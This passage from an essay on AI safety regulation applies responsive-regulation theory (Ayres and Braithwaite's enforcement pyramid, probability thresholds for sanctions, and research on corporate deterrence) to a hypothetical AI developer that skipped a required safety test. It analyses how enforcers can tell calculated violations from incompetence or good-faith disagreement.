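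| Response | Average harm with the memo (79%) | Average harm without it (39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction at once | 8.4 | 24.4 |
| Order with no follow-up | 47.4 | 23.4 |
| Order, then a sanction if the company misses an easy date | 29.3 | 16.5 |

Without the memo, the third response is best because the company's reply is evidence of whether it calculated. If Company A misses the date, the chance that it calculated rises from 39% to 72%. If it meets the date, the chance falls only to 30%, since a calculating company that expects the enforcer to check will usually comply. Making the release software reject untested models would be a good requirement to set for the easy date.

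These figures leave out any harm that happens while the enforcer waits. The omission is minor for a late report but serious for a skipped biological-weapons test. The first criterion Scholz lists for how far the law should guard against corporate errors is whether anyone can reverse the harm or compensate for it. If the next skipped test might let a model help with a mass-casualty attack, the loss from leniency is much higher than 60, and the threshold falls.

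| Harm from treating a calculating company leniently | Probability above which a harsh response is better |
|---|---|
| 60 | 40% |
| 160 | 20% |
| 360 | 10% |
| 760 | 5% |

At 360, the enforcer should act harshly even without the memo. But a fine does not make an untested model safer, so the urgent step is to suspend the model until it passes testing. The enforcer can base the suspension on the danger alone, which is the same whether the company was careless or calculating, and decide on the fine once it knows more about the cause. A suspension can also be a mistake. If wrongly halting a popular model did 240 units of harm instead of 40, the threshold in the third row would return to 40%.

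### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite designed responsive regulation for enforcers who don't know what kind of company they are dealing with. The enforcer starts at the bottom of a pyramid of measures, climbs a step each time the company fails to respond, and comes back down when the company cooperates. The left column gives their example, and the right column applies it to Company A.

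| Step | What it could mean for Company A |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | An official explains why the test matters and asks the company to run it |
| Warning letter | The regulator sets a date and names the next step |
| Civil penalty | The company pays a fine larger than its gain from the early launch |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors bring charges, for example if staff lied about the test |
| Temporary suspension of a license | The company stops selling the model until it passes |
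| Permanent revocation | The company can no longer release such models |

The logic comes partly from game theory. A regulator and a company both gain from cooperating, but each can gain more in the short run by taking advantage of the other. The company can exaggerate its voluntary efforts, and the regulator can punish every small fault the company discloses. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the regulator can sustain cooperation by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then responding in kind to the company's last move.

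This lets the regulator act before it knows the cause of a violation. A company that wants to obey complies at the first or second step. One that weighs costs should comply when the next step would cost it more than compliance. An incompetent company can accept advice from consultants along the way, and a company too hostile to respond to incentives eventually loses its license.

Starting with persuasion also helps the regulator find out what happened. When Braithwaite and his colleagues accompanied nursing-home inspectors in the United States and Australia, a staff member gave the team a useful tip in nearly every inspection they saw. Safety directors at coal mines took inspectors aside, told them that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and pointed them to the files that proved it. Inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little. Similarly, a member of Company A's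 testing team might tell a friendly official that the company had refused a request for more staff.

### Why the top has to be credible

Company A gained $150 million from its early launch. If the highest step costs the company less than that, it can refuse every earlier request and still profit. Delay can be profitable even when compliance costs little. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a rational firm will often delay complying if it expects to negotiate a better deal later. Escalating penalties and more frequent inspections remove the reward for waiting.

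A severe sanction alone isn't enough, because the company may know that the regulator would never dare to use it. For example, a regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator a next step it would actually take. Scholz adds that they limit the damage from misunderstandings, since a regulator that wrongly suspects bad faith can impose a small penalty and restore cooperation quickly.

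SB 53 has only one step of an enforcement pyramid, a penalty of at most $1 million. The AI Act has several, from requests for information to requests to fix or withdraw a model to fines of up to 3% of turnover. Neither law requires developers to hold a license, so neither has the final step of revoking one.

The evidence that regulators act more gently when they hold severe powers is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers, such as the power to take over a bank, and hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency might also leave a power unused because it is timid or too close to the industry. Scholz reports stronger evidence from American workplace safety. Jurisdictions that cooperated by default, with rare but intensive punishment, reduced injuries more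 efficiently than those with a less flexible, deterrence-based approach.

Some regulators have made up for weak penalties by bluffing. The legal scholar Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors, who could expect courts to impose only tiny fines, stressed the humiliation of a court appearance and presented prosecution as inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such bluffing would work for long in a country as litigious as the United States. It seems even less likely to work on an AI company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and excellent lawyers.

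Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. It rises from self-regulation to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them, and then to ordinary regulation with increasingly automatic punishment. American AI developers have already moved up this pyramid. They made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and California's SB 53 now makes their own safety frameworks enforceable, although the state doesn't approve them first. The prospect of stricter regulation for the whole industry gives developers a reason to press a careless rival to improve.

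### Harm before escalation, and feigned confusion

The pyramid depends on repeated dealings between regulator and company, and a disaster may happen before the second one. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a determined profit-maximizer whom the regulator meets only once, but they argue that always punishing one-off offenders would cost too much except for the most serious offenses. Skipping a test for mass-casualty risks would presumably be one of those. The enforcer can drop the presumption of starting at the bottom when the threshold is low enough. At a threshold of 10%, the enforcer can begin with suspension and move down the pyramid once the model passes the test.

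Regulators in other fields have also found it hard to escalate enforcement gradually, as Mascini (2013) notes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask how theories like the pyramid help a government department that can't easily move its staff and inspections to where it needs them. This is a serious question for AI, because a regulator can't begin to escalate until it learns that a test is missing.

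A calculating company can also exploit a mild first response by skipping the test, launching early, and apologizing for misreading its own promise. As with cure periods and self-reporting, the best defense is to take back what the company gained at every level of penalty, including the lowest, though SB 53's penalty cap is too low to recover a gain of $150 million. The second-best defense is to answer the first excuse in writing, so that the same excuse is hard to believe the next time.

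A company might then claim to be confused by a different rule each year. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a precept from the political scientist Robert Goodin, "Forgive but never forget". The regulator gives the company a fresh start in each new case but remembers what it learned from the earlier ones. If Company A has misunderstood four rules in four years, and each misunderstanding brought a launch forward, the enforcer should start the fifth case with a tougher response.

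Finally, officials who choose when to escalate may become too friendly with the few companies they oversee. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which gives public-interest groups a recognized role in enforcement alongside the regulator and the company. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, already does some of this work without such a role. These groups are biased toward punishment, because it is easier to present as a campaign victory than a training program.

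### Whether companies are calculators by nature

The British criminologists Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs opposed starting with persuasion. In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism* (1990), they rejected on both logical and empirical grounds the view that companies are mostly "political citizens" who sometimes err, and that regulators should therefore advise them rather than police them. They argued that a corporation is a calculator by nature because it exists to make a profit, whatever its managers are like as people. They thought much of what others call incompetence results from putting profit first, which leads a company to spend too little on safety. They wanted tougher enforcement and a legal framework better suited to holding corporations criminally responsible.

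Hawkins (1990) replied to Pearce and Tombs in the same issue of the journal, in *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally*. An Aunt Sally is a fairground dummy that people throw things at, and Hawkins meant that Pearce and Tombs were attacking a position nobody holds. He argued, mainly on practical grounds, that enforcers have to choose when to punish and when to persuade, because they have few resources and companies commit vast numbers of violations, many of them minor. He also argued that no single strategy motivates every company to comply. He published a second reply, *More of the Same from Pearce and Tombs*, in 1991.

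Part of the disagreement is about the probability an enforcer should start from. The 39% for Company A was based on a 30% starting chance that the violation was calculated. Someone persuaded by Pearce and Tombs might start from 70%. The same evidence would then give 78% without the memo, and the enforcer would sanction at once. So when the evidence is weak, an enforcer's general view of companies can decide the case.

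Braithwaite's fieldwork counts against the claim that all companies calculate all the time. He accompanied inspectors in places where the government never prosecuted nursing homes, and for-profit homes still quite often agreed to costly changes, "because it is the law" or because the residents would benefit. Pearce and Tombs could answer that looking after residents is good for business, or that managers who see residents every day are unusual. AI developers' executives never meet most of the people a dangerous model could hurt, so this evidence applies poorly to them.

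Hawkins's strongest argument also applies poorly to AI. Inspectors who oversee thousands of factories can't investigate every breach, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could examine each serious violation in depth. His other argument still applies, because a fine won't help a developer that doesn't know how to run the test. On balance, an enforcer has less reason to begin gently with AI companies than in most industries, mainly because there are few of them and the possible harm is great. Neither point shows how often developers break rules deliberately.

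### Incompetence that leaders choose

The three causes can occur together in one company. Suppose Company A's testing team asked for six more people, the finance chief refused, and the team later lost track of a test. The team's failure was incompetence, but the violation was calculated if the finance chief knew that tests would be missed without more staff and refused anyway.

A company can also choose a compliance program that is good enough to protect it legally but too weak to prevent violations. Laufer, in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that firms which buy only as much compliance as they need to shift liability then have less reason to take care. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on "wayward" employees. Company A, for example, would point to its written policy and fire the engineer who forgot the test. An enforcer should therefore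 ask who set the testing budget, and whether the sales and product teams grew while the testing team did not.

The response should address both the team and its leaders. An order to fill the vacancies and train the staff fixes the team, but leaders who understaffed it once can do so again after the enforcer leaves. A penalty on the company, or on the executive who refused the staff, gives leaders less to gain from understaffing. If the enforcer can't tell whether the refusal was knowing, it should consider the company's wealth. The 40 units of harm from wrongly punishing an incompetent company partly reflect money it could have spent on compliance, and a company with $20 billion in revenue can pay a fine and still hire six people. If the figure for such a company is 20, the threshold for a sanction drops to 25%, and the enforcer should sanction Company A even without the memo. The figure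 shouldn't fall to zero, because wrongful punishment would still make the company less open with regulators.

Self-deception, the subject of Langevoort's essay in The Regulatory Review, makes the cause of a violation even harder to identify. He mentions a study that compared companies by their senior executives' political leanings. Republican-led companies faced more charges of environmental and employment violations, while Democrat-led ones were more prone to financial misreporting and intellectual-property claims. The effects weren't large, but he finds it plausible that each group took some rules less seriously than others. An AI executive who thinks copyright law is obsolete, or that safety testing is only for show, might also come to take the relevant rules less seriously.

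An executive whose reading of a rule follows their incentives isn't quite an objector, but isn't quite a calculator either, since they never deliberately weighed the fine. Larger fines may have little effect on overconfident executives who don't expect to be caught. A direct warning that names the rule and the next sanction should work better because it leaves less room for a convenient interpretation. Langevoort also suggests giving compliance departments real power, since their staff have an interest in taking the rules seriously. He calls the broader effort to regulate corporate culture "horribly under-theorized", so this advice is only a reasonable guess.

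### What the research on combined measures found

If an enforcer can't tell whether a violation was deliberate or due to incompetence, it seems sensible to use several measures at once. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) offers some support for this. It pooled 80 results from 58 studies of legal measures against corporate crime, grouped into new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of measures. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent deterrent effect on both companies and individuals.

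The reviewers compare combinations to responsive regulation and to "pulling levers", a policing strategy in which officers threaten a gang with every available sanction if it commits violence, and often offer its members help. They also suggest that consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element may substantially reduce corporate offending.

One reason for caution is that the same four researchers had reached a gloomier conclusion in Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. Most effects in that review pointed toward deterrence but were not statistically significant, and some measures seemed to make offending worse. Regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, whereas its significant effect in the review two years later was on companies. Studies with weaker designs also tended to show stronger deterrence. The International Initiative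 for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, gives the Simpson review a high confidence rating and the Schell-Busey review a low one.

The reviewers later warned that pooling studies is problematic when the subject is as loosely defined as corporate crime (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*). Braithwaite, whose theory the finding supports, called the review "diligent and systematic" but acknowledged limits in the studies behind most of its tests (*In Search of Donald Campbell*).

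Even if the finding is right, it doesn't explain why combinations work or which ones to use. They may succeed because one measure works on calculating companies and another on incompetent ones. Or the regulators that use several measures may be better funded and more attentive. The finding modestly supports pairing an order with the recovery of Company A's gain, but it isn't direct evidence about AI developers.

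### Signs that the diagnosis was wrong

The enforcer should keep testing its diagnosis after it has chosen a remedy, watching for signs of a different cause from the one it assumed.

| Assumed cause and remedy | What happens next | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, so the enforcer fined the company | It pays and cuts bonuses for early launches, but still misses tests, including some that would have delayed nothing | Incompetence |
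| Calculation, so the enforcer fined the company | It runs every test under protest and takes the meaning of the rule to court | Good-faith disagreement |
| Incompetence, so the enforcer helped it build a testing team | The team runs the tests that the enforcer checks and skips profitable ones that it doesn't | Calculation |
| Good-faith disagreement, so the regulator clarified the rule | It finds a new objection as soon as the regulator answers the old one | Calculation |
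| Good-faith disagreement, so the regulator clarified the rule | It accepts the new wording and then forgets a test | Incompetence |

New violations after a harsh remedy are harder to interpret. The penalty may have been too small, but Kluin and colleagues point out that too much oversight can itself provoke offending when managers see it as overzealous or unfair. A larger fine would help in the first case but could make things worse in the second. If the new violations bring the company no profit and its managers complain that the regulator singled them out, defiance is the better explanation, and the enforcer might do more by explaining its reasons and easing minor demands.

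The number of actions an enforcer has taken doesn't show whether its remedy worked. *Building Better Compliance* observes that a year without enforcement actions could mean that every company obeyed or that every company did as it liked. It recommends tracking what the regulator does, how companies' behavior changes, and whether the problem behind the rule gets smaller. Improvement can also have causes other than the remedy. American air became cleaner partly because polluting factories moved abroad, and Company A might skip fewer tests only because it released fewer models. The enforcer should therefore count missed tests per release and compare Company A with its rivals over the same period.

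Suppose that after a remedy, Company A goes from five missed tests per 100 releases to one, while its rivals stay at five. The remedy has probably worked, but a diagnosis of incompetence may still be wrong, because a calculating company may comply as long as it expects the enforcer to check.
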